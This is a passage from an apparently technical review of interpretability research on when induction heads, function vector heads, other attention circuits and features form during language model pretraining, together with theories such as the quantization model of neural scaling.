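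Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads formed (p = 0.966). The best estimate is that a model a hundred times as large forms them after about 1 per cent fewer updates, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 45 per cent fewer to 78 per cent more. The data therefore rule out a strong dependence on size, but not a moderate one.

For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the calculation is

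N = 573,800 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens

At 2,097,152 tokens per update, that is about 390 updates, or 0.3 per cent of the run. The law was fitted partly to Pythia models, so this is not an independent prediction. Those models also provide the law's only data above about half a million tokens per update.

Current training commonly uses larger batches than Pythia's, so estimating the onset requires extrapolating the law. For a hypothetical run with 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens per batch, or 16.8 million tokens per update, the law predicts onset after 128 updates, or 2.1 billion tokens. This may well be too early, because quadrupling the batch from 128 to 512 sequences in the experiments reduced the number of updates before onset by only 16 per cent, while the law predicts 40 per cent. If batches larger than Pythia's did not reduce the number of updates below Pythia's 390, the onset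 in the hypothetical run would come at 6.6 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues also suspect that very long contexts delay the onset, since the head has more positions to search. Still, even 6.6 billion tokens is less than 0.05 per cent of a 15-trillion-token run.

### Repeated pairs in the training text

Induction heads are useful only if pairs of tokens recur within the same text. Models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. In natural web text, more than 95 per cent of such short sequences contain no repeated pair.

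Aoyama and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of context length by keeping sequences at 64 tokens and selecting training text with more or fewer repeated pairs. More repetition made the final induction heads stronger but did not significantly change when they began to form. When only 30 per cent of sequences contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

They then generated artificial text in which they could control two quantities. Frequency is the proportion of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, have the same successor as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

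Across 60 models, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. With a reliability of 0.1, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. With a frequency of 0.1, they formed whenever reliability was at least 0.3. The fitted boundary, where the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of 0.5, is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

This makes sense because the head copies what followed A earlier, which usually makes the prediction worse when A recurs often but something different follows it each time.

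The boundary does not transfer directly to real text. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, frequency averages 0.17 and reliability only 0.07, far below the boundary, yet models trained on such passages did form induction heads, possibly because repetition in real text is uneven. Names and technical terms recur reliably, while common words have many different successors. In the artificial text, one rate applied to all tokens. The Pile, on which Pythia was trained, is much more repetitive, with frequency averaging 0.72 and reliability 0.56 in its 2,048-token passages.

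In a final experiment, Aoyama and colleagues changed other properties of the artificial language. When repetition was very frequent and reliable, induction heads formed whenever each token depended on the one before it. When repetition had a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, they formed only in a language that also had word categories and, like natural language, a few very common words and many rare ones.

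### Early heads and final heads

After induction heads form, which heads play that role can change. Xu studied this in a single-author preprint, using one training run each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The test text was mostly filler and contained a random pair A B, with A again at the end. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave B at least 50 times as much attention as it gave other positions on average.

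| Model | Induction heads in the final model | Two-thirds of these present by | Share of the run | All present by | Overlap of first and final sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 6 billion tokens | 2.0% | 80 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 10 billion | 0.3% | 3,048 billion (end of run) | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 41 billion | 0.8% | 1,677 billion | 0.29 |

The overlap is the number of heads in both the first and the final set, divided by the number in either. It is low even though most final heads appear early, because the early sets also contain heads that later drop out, and some final heads join late. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads gave B 165 and 156 times the average attention, but these ratios fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. One of Pythia's final heads did not pass the test when the circuit first formed, but later reached a ratio of 113. In OLMo, no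 head dropped out, so the low overlap comes entirely from heads that joined late.

Each final set has only three or four heads, so adding or removing one changes these percentages a great deal. Xu found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5 when the threshold for counting a head varied from 30 to 100.

Xu also used ablation to test whether heads that lost the induction pattern still mattered. Three such heads in Pythia had become attention sinks, which place most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Removing them when the circuit first formed cut accuracy on the test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training did no harm.

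OLMoE's two strongest early heads had instead become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its previous occurrence. Removing one of them from the final model still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points. Removing a third head, which had detected duplicates throughout training and never passed the induction test, reduced it by 3.2 points. Finding the earlier occurrence is the first step in the version of the circuit that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, so these heads may still have been part of the mechanism. The final models answered only 4 to 5 per cent of the test items correctly, so differences of 3 points are large but also noisy. Xu found that removing random heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect.

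Attention sinks mostly developed long after the first induction heads. In OLMo, none had formed by 52 billion tokens, but they made up 7 per cent of heads at 117 billion and 70 per cent at 264 billion. Heads that became sinks remained sinks, while the set of induction heads kept changing. So even when induction appears early, the particular heads that perform it can change for most of the run.

### Why studies give different dates

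Published dates for the formation of induction heads range from about 20 million to more than 20 billion tokens.

| Study and models | Tokens per update | Event | Tokens at that event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues, smallest of the settings repeated with several seeds | 1,024 | Prefix-matching score starts to rise | 0.02 billion |
| Aoyama and colleagues, law applied to Pythia | 2.1 million | Prefix-matching score starts to rise | 0.8 billion |
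| Olsson and colleagues, small models | 1.0 million | Phase change | 1 to 3 billion |
| Olsson and colleagues, general window | 1.0 million or more | Phase change | 2.5 to 5 billion |
| Xu, Pythia 1B | 2.1 million | Three heads pass the threshold | 6 billion |
| Xu, OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.2 million | Three heads pass the threshold | 20 billion |
| Xu, OLMo 1B | 2.1 million | Three heads pass the threshold | 23 billion |

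Part of the spread arises because some estimates use the onset of a rise and others use a threshold well into it. Aoyama and colleagues also found that models begin to give the right answer somewhat after the heads begin to attend to the right place. In Pythia, their fits put the start of the rise at about 0.95 billion tokens for accuracy and 0.82 billion for attention.

Checkpoint spacing matters even more in Xu's figures. The main series for Pythia 1B jumps from 1.1 billion tokens to 6.3 billion. The head that ended up strongest gave B only 4 times the average attention at the first of these checkpoints and 172 times at the second. In a separate measurement in the same paper, the model's strongest head already had a ratio of 125 at 2.1 billion tokens. At least one induction head had therefore passed the threshold by then, and the date of 6 billion largely reflects the gap in the series.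 For OLMoE, 20 billion tokens is just the first public checkpoint. If the law of Aoyama and colleagues holds at twice the largest batch size in their data, OLMoE's induction heads would have begun to form at a little over 1 billion tokens.

Olsson and colleagues had a similar problem with their larger models. They saved checkpoints at doubling intervals, so most sizes had one at 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion. The phase change could have happened anywhere between the two.

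Batch size and context length account for most, but not all, of the difference between the first two rows of the table. For the small models of Olsson and colleagues, trained with 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per batch, the law gives an onset of about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed 1 to 3 billion. This is another extrapolation, because their contexts were four times as long as any used to fit the law. The slow rise in their learning rate may also have delayed the change, and the phase change comes after the onset.

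An abrupt improvement in a whole model may not come from an abrupt change in any single head. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their contributions added up to an abrupt overall improvement.

Measuring training progress in percentages rather than tokens can reverse which of two models appears to form induction heads earlier. OLMo took more tokens than Pythia to form two-thirds of its final induction heads, and it took a smaller percentage of its training run only because that run was ten times as long.

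## Other circuits that form early, and the later heads behind few-shot learning

In the circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John", induction heads only signal that a name has occurred twice, and other heads produce the answer. To find out when those other heads form, Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They also measured how well models with up to 12 billion parameters performed the same tasks.

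### Four simple tasks

They chose four tasks that small models can learn and that other researchers had already studied:

| Task | Example | Correct preference | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" | Mary gives the drink |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | A woman's name replaces "Paul" |
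| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | An ending above 32 | The war starts in 1701 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | "The key on the cabinet" |

For the first two tasks, the measure is the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The other two tasks have several right and wrong answers, so the measure is a difference in total probability. For a war that began in 1732, it is

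score = Σ p(y) for y from 33 to 99 − Σ p(y) for y from 00 to 32

where p(y) is the probability of the two-digit ending y. A model that always gave a later year would score 1, and one that spread its probability evenly over the hundred endings would score 0.34.

Patching every connection in every checkpoint would take too long, so Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much the result would change if each connection between two components carried its value from the altered sentence. The number of passes this takes through the network doesn't grow with the number of connections. They built each circuit from the highest-ranked connections and tested it while all other connections carried values from the altered sentence.

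The ranking is only an estimate, so they checked the roles of individual heads by path patching. This variant of activation patching changes what one head passes to particular later components while holding the other heads fixed.

### Choosing between two names

Pythia's indirect-object circuit follows the same three steps as the one in GPT-2 small: it detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it, and copies the other name. In all but the smallest model that learns the task, duplicate-token heads help induction heads detect the repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then steer attention away from the repeated name. In the final step, name-mover heads copy the other name, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a word the network is about to predict if that word already occurs in the text.

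In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads make the answer worse because they suppress "Mary". In Pythia they improve it, because both names are already strong candidates by the time these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often, "John".

To score a name mover, Tigges and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a given name. The copy score is the proportion of cases in which that name is among the five tokens the output favours most. For copy suppression, they used

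score = 1 − D_S / D_M

D_M is the average change in the model's predictions when the head's whole output is replaced by its mean. D_S is the change when the head keeps only its suppressing behaviour. A score of 1 means suppression accounts for the head's entire effect.

Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, or 0.7 to 2.7 per cent of the way through a Pythia run, just before or while the models learned to choose the right name. Copy-suppression heads formed over the same period, though how fast they formed and how strong they became varied more between models.

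### Completing a year

The greater-than task relies partly on successor heads, which find an item in an ordered series and promote the next one, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". If such a head attends to "32", it promotes "33", which is a valid ending. Tigges and colleagues tested each head on numbers, weekdays and months, and gave it a succession score, the proportion of items for which it promoted the true successor more than any other item in the test.

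In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models began to solve the greater-than task immediately afterwards. Successor heads formed at about the same time. Their measured behaviour later weakened, but performance on the task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been contributing, each with a larger effect. MLPs also contribute to this task, but researchers understand their role less well, so the heads alone do not fully explain how the ability develops.

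The match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tigges and colleagues summed scores only for heads inside the circuit at each checkpoint. A head that copied names before a working circuit existed could be missing from the curve. They also did not intervene during training, whereas Olsson and colleagues did with their smeared-key models. The evidence that these heads produce the improvement is their large effect in the circuits, together with the timing.

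### Similar timing at different sizes

Larger models did not generally learn these tasks after fewer tokens. Above a modest size, all models learned the pronoun and greater-than tasks at about the same rate. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the indirect-object task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues also looked at results from the original Pythia runs on four sets of harder questions, including school science and physical common sense. There too, increasing model size sped up learning only up to a point.

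All Pythia sizes share the same data order and batch size, so the common schedule could come from the data, and another model family might have a different schedule. The choice of the four main tasks also makes this result more likely, since Tigges and colleagues picked them because small models can learn them. They expect that circuits for harder tasks, which allow more varied solutions, may develop differently.

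If the schedule holds, small compute-optimal models are the most likely to stop training too soon. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 160 million parameters would train on 3.2 billion tokens and might finish before its name movers formed. One with 2.8 billion parameters would train on 56 billion tokens, seven times the latest token count at which name movers formed. This assumes that a circuit forms after the same number of tokens in a short run as in a long one, although the learning rate would fall sooner in the short one.

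### The same algorithm with different heads

In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head stopped functioning as one towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer started to. Performance on the tasks stayed steady through these changes.

Tigges and colleagues wanted to know whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. At each checkpoint they identified the heads that currently played each role in the indirect-object circuit. For each of the three steps they then computed

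share = effect of the identified heads / effect of all heads that could influence that step

The known types of head supplied a roughly level share of the effect from the formation of the circuit to the end of training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their share was above 70 per cent for the final step and generally above 50 per cent for the others. If the network had switched to a different method, other heads would have taken over and this share would have fallen, so the result is good evidence that the main algorithm persisted. However, unidentified heads still supplied a substantial part of the effect at some steps.

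The full list of components in a circuit was less stable. It fluctuated most in the two smallest models, and the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Larger models also tended to use more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for pronouns to 0.9 for the greater-than task.

### Function vector heads

None of these four tasks requires a model to work out from examples what to do, but few-shot prompts do. Such a prompt might list ten countries, each followed by its capital, and then an eleventh country. An induction head cannot copy the answer, because the eleventh capital is not in the prompt.

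Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues found at the same time that the outputs of certain heads encode the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. Adding this encoding, called a function vector, to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without any examples. The heads that produce function vectors are called function vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They computed a function vector score for each head in three stages:

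1. They averaged the head's output over many prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced the head's output with the average from the first stage, and measured how far this moved the model towards the correct answer.

In symbols, the score of head a on a shuffled prompt p is

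S(a) = f(p | a := ā)[y] − f(p)[y]

where ā is the head's average output on correct prompts and f(…)[y] is the model's output for the correct answer y. The final score is an average over many tasks, such as giving antonyms, forming plurals and translating words into French.

To check that the heads carried information about the task, Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top 2 per cent. They inserted this sum a third of the way through the network while the model processed shuffled prompts. This restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B.

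Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both induction score and function vector score, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Function vector heads also tend to lie slightly deeper in the network. The two scores are still related, because in most models the function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

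### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 per cent of each model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the heads. Removing the top function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. But removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing heads at random.

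That remaining damage could have come from heads that scored highly on both measures. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2 per cent of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and sparing the top 2 per cent of induction heads when they removed function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. That model has 48 heads, so the top 2 per cent is a single head.

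For the token-loss difference, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had no noticeably larger effect than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues had found a much larger role for induction heads in small models, but their clearest results came from models without MLPs.

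A plausible reason for the contrast is that ordinary text repeats many names and phrases, so copying lowers the loss late in a passage, whereas the answer in a few-shot task is often a word that has not appeared earlier. Previous studies that credited induction heads with few-shot learning either measured the token-loss difference or did not separate the two kinds of head.

### When function vector heads form

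Yin and Steinhardt also measured both scores at eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around update 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Function vector heads appeared at around update 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, 11 per cent of the way through the run. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function vector scores rose gradually until the end of training. The dates are approximate because there were so few checkpoints, but if the checkpoints in between were reasonably spread, their spacing alone can't explain a sixteenfold difference.

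Few-shot accuracy began to improve before function vector heads formed, at about the same time as induction heads did, and it kept improving throughout training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contribute to the first rise and function vector heads to the later gains. They removed heads only from finished models, so their ablations cannot confirm this. Induction heads hardly matter for few-shot accuracy at the end of training, but they may have mattered a great deal at 5 billion tokens.

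There is therefore good evidence that in-context learning appears early when it is measured by the token-loss difference, which reached roughly its final level by about 5 billion tokens in Olsson and colleagues' models. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve early but continues to improve later. In larger, fully trained models, it depends mainly on heads that form later and keep strengthening until the end of Pythia's training.

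This delay could matter for a compute-optimal model. A compute-optimal run would last 28 billion tokens for Pythia 1.4B, slightly less than the 34 billion at which function vector heads appeared. For Pythia 6.9B it would last 138 billion tokens, and the heads would appear a quarter of the way through. But 34 billion tokens is only 0.2 per cent of a 15-trillion-token run like that of Llama 3 8B. These comparisons again assume that the heads appear after the same number of tokens in each run.

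### Induction heads that change function

Many of the heads that became function vector heads first had induction scores as high as those of specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

They propose two explanations and favour the one in which a head first learns to find and copy matching text (induction), and training later replaces this with the more effective function vector mechanism. But some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every head needs to pass through that stage. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form.

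Alternatively, these heads may perform both induction and another function, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is divided between the two. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function vector heads without strong induction scores still harms few-shot accuracy. But their experiment spared only the top 2 per cent of induction heads, and most function vector heads rank fairly high for induction, so the heads they removed may still have performed some induction.

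### Features that develop later

Research on features provides another way to test whether more abstract mechanisms come later. A feature is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, such as a plural noun. A crosscoder is a separate network that researchers train to describe the activity of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. It approximates the activity at checkpoint c as

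activity at c ≈ b_c + Σ f_i(x) · d_i,c, summed over features i

where b_c is a constant for that checkpoint, f_i(x) is how active feature i is on text x, and d_i,c is the feature's direction at checkpoint c. Training penalises unnecessary features, so d_i,c shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent. Its length therefore traces the feature's growth.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 6.9B. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around update 1,000, the same checkpoint where Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads, but they reached full strength at very different times. Most then persisted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

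Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from the smaller model on a scale of 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31), with complexity accounting for about a tenth of the variation in when features peak. This does not show that complex features also start to form later.

Ge and colleagues sorted some of the larger model's features by type. Those that respond to the previous token mostly arose between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training. Induction features, which become active when the first token of an earlier pair recurs, mostly arose between 21 and 210 billion. This is consistent with induction heads forming early, because the features are directions in the activity of one middle layer, and new ones can develop long after the network has heads that find and copy repeated text.

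In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared earlier in training than features that recognise the phrase between the subject and the verb. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's choice of verb.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also studied agreement between subjects and verbs. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer at three checkpoints and expressed each contribution as a share of the total:

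share at c = |E_c| / (|E_1| + |E_2| + |E_3|)

E_c estimates how much switching off the feature at checkpoint c changes the model's preference for the right verb. In Pythia 1B, a feature that detects the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the same points, and a feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", had shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82.

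Accuracy on these tasks rose from about 50 per cent at 128 million tokens to over 90 per cent at 4 billion and then stayed level, but new grammatical features continued to develop. In OLMo 1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but more abstract features still appeared up to 3 trillion. In BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, languages written in Latin script shared more of their important features at the end of training than at 6 billion tokens. A network can therefore keep changing internally after its benchmark accuracy stops improving.

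Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand and found those from early checkpoints harder to interpret, so some early features may look less abstract than they are. Their last two Pythia checkpoints are also 282 billion tokens apart, which makes it hard to tell when a late feature formed between them.

Heads also became more specialised during training in a study of factual recall. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced which heads in OLMo 7B contributed to sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They called a head general if it contributed across the tokens of many sentences, and specialised if it contributed mainly to particular parts, such as the answers for one type of fact.

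At their first checkpoint, 20 billion tokens into training, 113 of the 1,024 heads were active by this measure, and 94 of those were general. In the final model, after 2.7 trillion tokens, 423 were active and 233 of those were general. The share of active heads with specialised roles rose from 17 to 45 per cent. Heads specific to individual facts changed most. The set in the final model overlapped by only 0.2 with the set at the previous checkpoint studied, although the two were 1.9 trillion tokens apart. MLPs looked more stable, but Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer's MLP as a single unit, which could hide changes among its neurons.

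Hakimi and colleagues found that general heads came first, whereas Bayazit and colleagues found that specific features did. These results are compatible because "general" means different things in the two studies. A head can contribute to almost every sentence while the features it helps to produce respond only to particular word fragments. In both studies, the features and the division of work among heads keep developing long after the first circuits form.

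## Why common patterns are learned first

In the Pythia models, the heads that copy names form within about 8 billion tokens, while some grammatical features keep growing until training ends at 300 billion. A mechanism affects the average loss only in proportion to how often it is needed to predict the text, so distance from convergence can't explain this difference.

Suppose a mechanism saves 5 nats each time it applies. Learning it lowers the loss by 0.005 nats if it applies once in every 1,000 tokens, but by only five billionths of a nat, too little to detect, if it applies once in a billion. Chinchilla's estimated distance from convergence, 0.075 nats, could therefore reflect 15 missing common mechanisms or 15 million missing rare ones. Whether a particular mechanism has formed depends on how often it has applied during training and how hard it is to learn.

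### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offered a theory of why the loss falls smoothly even though particular abilities often appear suddenly. It makes three assumptions:

1. Prediction divides into separate skills, or quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a series of numbers. A network has either learned a skill or it hasn't.
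2. Networks learn the skills in order of how much each one reduces the loss.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the skills follow a power law.

If k is a skill's rank, the probability that a random token calls for it is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all ranks, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss from b to a on the tokens that need it. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of about

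L_n = a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1))

The second term comes entirely from skills the network has not learned. It shrinks smoothly as n grows because the average combines many small jumps.

Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from the way loss falls with size in the six smallest Pythia models they tested. At that value, a network that had fully learned the 1,000 most common skills would still have 54 per cent of its initial excess loss, and after a million skills it would have 30 per cent. These figures are very sensitive to α. With an exponent of 0.35, close to the one in the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, only 7 per cent would remain after 1,000 skills. With either exponent, all of the remaining excess comes from rarer skills that the network has not yet learned.

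### Tokens needed for each skill

Now suppose that a network learns a skill once it has met τ uses of it. After D tokens, skill k has come up about D · p_k times, so the network learns it when D · p_k = τ. The number of tokens needed is

D_k = τ / p_k

Since p_k falls as k^−(α+1), the number of skills learned from D tokens grows as

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

and the excess loss falls as D^−α/(α+1). With α at 0.083, ten times as much text gives 8.4 times as many skills but removes only 16 per cent of the excess loss.

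Michaud and colleagues assume a fixed threshold for training sets that a network sees many times. For a single pass, they assume the number of updates needed is proportional to 1/p_k, because a rarely used skill contributes little to the average update. Both assumptions lead to the same exponents.

The following figures use a threshold of τ = 100,000 uses, which is invented for illustration.

| How often the pattern comes up | Tokens needed | Compared with a Pythia run (300 billion tokens) | Compared with a 15-trillion-token run |
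|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tokens | 100 million | 0.03% | 0.0007% |
| Once in a million | 100 billion | 33% | 0.7% |
| Once in 100 million | 10 trillion | 33 times as long | 67% |
| Once in a billion | 100 trillion | 330 times as long | 7 times as long |

On these numbers, a Pythia run is long enough for the network to learn any pattern that occurs at least once every 3 million tokens. A 15-trillion-token run is long enough for patterns that occur at least once every 150 million. Both runs are long enough for the pattern in the first row, but even the longer one is far too short for the pattern in the last.

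### Tests of the theory

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data that satisfied its assumptions. Each input specified one of 500 subtasks and contained 100 random bits, and the network had to determine whether the sum of three bits, chosen for that subtask, was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. This confirms that the mechanism can work when the data has the structure the theory assumes.

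For real text, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and computed each token's gradient, the direction in which training on that token would push the weights. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that the same parameters probably handle them. Many of the groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory implies that, when groups are ranked from largest to smallest, their size should fall as a power of rank with an exponent of 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but tests it only weakly.

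The 1/p_k rule also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, a follow-up with three of the same authors, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two tasks, one of which came up ten times less often. They used Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales the change to each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times expected from the rule. In their simplified model of training, the common task at first determines the direction in which nearly every weight moves. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient shrinks, and the rescaling amplifies the remaining gradient from the rarer task. Without rescaling, learning time roughly followed the 1/p_k rule.

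In the extreme case, a network learns skills one after another, each taking the same time, so reaching skill k takes time proportional to k. Liu and colleagues point out that the loss should then fall with data at the same rate as with model size. That fits the re-fitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.37 for data and 0.35 for model size, better than the quantization model's prediction of 0.26 for data. When they trained networks on the 500-subtask problem, the exponents mostly fell between the two theories' predictions.

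This would help rare skills less than the two-task experiment suggests, because a rare skill is learned only after all the more common ones. With α at 0.083, the millionth skill takes a million times as long as the first under the domino rule and about 3 million times as long under the 1/p_k rule. With α at 0.35, the 1/p_k figure rises to about 130 million, so the choice of rule matters much more. Neither theory has been checked on patterns so rare that most batches contain none. With Pythia's batch size, a pattern that occurs once in a billion tokens appears in about one update in 480.

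### Why learning can look abrupt

Induction heads are useful on a large share of tokens, so it is unsurprising that they form early. They form suddenly because an induction head works only when several parts work together.

A calculation with three numbers shows the principle. Suppose gradient descent has to bring the product abc to 1, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)². The rate at which a grows is then

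da/dt = (1 − abc) · bc

If b and c already equal 1 and a starts at 0.01, the product reaches 0.73 after 1.3 units of time. If all three start at 0.01, reaching 0.73 takes 99.5 units, and the product stays below 0.125 for the first 98. Someone watching only the product would see a long plateau and then a sudden jump, although all three numbers were growing throughout.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a version of this calculation with vectors and then tested the idea in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each training sequence contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by another image of one of the two characters. The network had to label the third image. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for a long time, because the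 network had learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence. It then jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues separated the parts of the circuit using a method they call clamping. From the start of training, they fixed some of the network's internal activity at the values it would have if one part of the circuit already worked, and let the rest learn. They identified three subcircuits: the previous-token step in the first layer, and the matching and copying steps in the second.

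When the network had to learn only the copying, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning. When it had to learn only the matching, the curve was nearly smooth too. When the first layer was clamped and the network had to learn both copying and matching, a jump remained, but it took about 75,000 training iterations, compared with 200,000 in the full network. These results are causal evidence, as are those of the smeared-key experiment.

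Clamping also showed that similar delays can have different causes. Adding more characters slowed only the matching, while adding more labels slowed only the copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, although they did not test this.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found that a partial solution can be essential for reaching the full one. Each sequence in the task contained eight labelled items, with 32 possible labels. During a slow first phase, the network learned to guess one of the eight labels in the sequence, which raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 towards 1 in 8, and then accuracy jumped. Using a simplified model of the loss, Reddy traced this pattern to three nested steps. The output layer improved slowly until the loss began to drop steeply, and then both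 attention layers learned quickly.

Reddy then removed the benefit of guessing by using only eight labels and showing all of them in every sequence. Two of six runs learned the task, and the other four settled into a worse solution. So how long a mechanism takes to form depends partly on whether its intermediate stages improve prediction. A mechanism that doesn't improve prediction until it is complete could take far longer to form than the frequency of the pattern it handles suggests, or fail to form.

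Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out how long an induction head takes to form in a minimal transformer. Three numbers describe the head, and they grow in a fixed order: first the output step, then the matching, then the attention to the previous token. For a context of N labelled items, the output step takes time proportional to N to form, and the complete head takes time proportional to N². The complete head therefore takes about 100 times as long to form with 100 items as with 10.

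This happens because untrained attention spreads evenly over the context, so the correct label makes up only about 1/N of what the output step receives. The matching step's signal is diluted twice, because it also depends on an untrained first layer that returns a similarly weak signal. The first layer learns quickly once the output and matching steps are in place.

The proof relies on strong simplifications, such as starting all the weights at zero and using the whole data distribution for each update. Networks trained in this simplified setting did follow the quadratic curve, but language models do not seem to. Under the onset law of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads form after only 30 per cent more tokens when the context length doubles, and after fewer updates. One likely reason is that the minimal task scores a single prediction per sequence, while a language model learns from every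 position, and longer passages contain more repeated pairs.

### Clustered data and rare items

A network can name an item using labelled examples in its context (in-context learning) or associations stored in its weights (in-weights learning). Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied what determines which it uses in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). According to Reddy, they trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of labelled images and varied how the classes were distributed. In-context learning did better when items of the same class occurred in clusters, when there were many classes, and when items within a class varied. All three properties are typical of language, where, for example, a name may be absent from most documents but occur many times in one.

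Reddy reproduced these effects in a two-layer network and explained them as a race between memorisation and in-context learning. More classes slow memorisation, and clustering speeds up in-context learning by putting more relevant examples in each sequence. If in-context learning develops first, the loss falls close to zero, leaving little gradient to drive memorisation.

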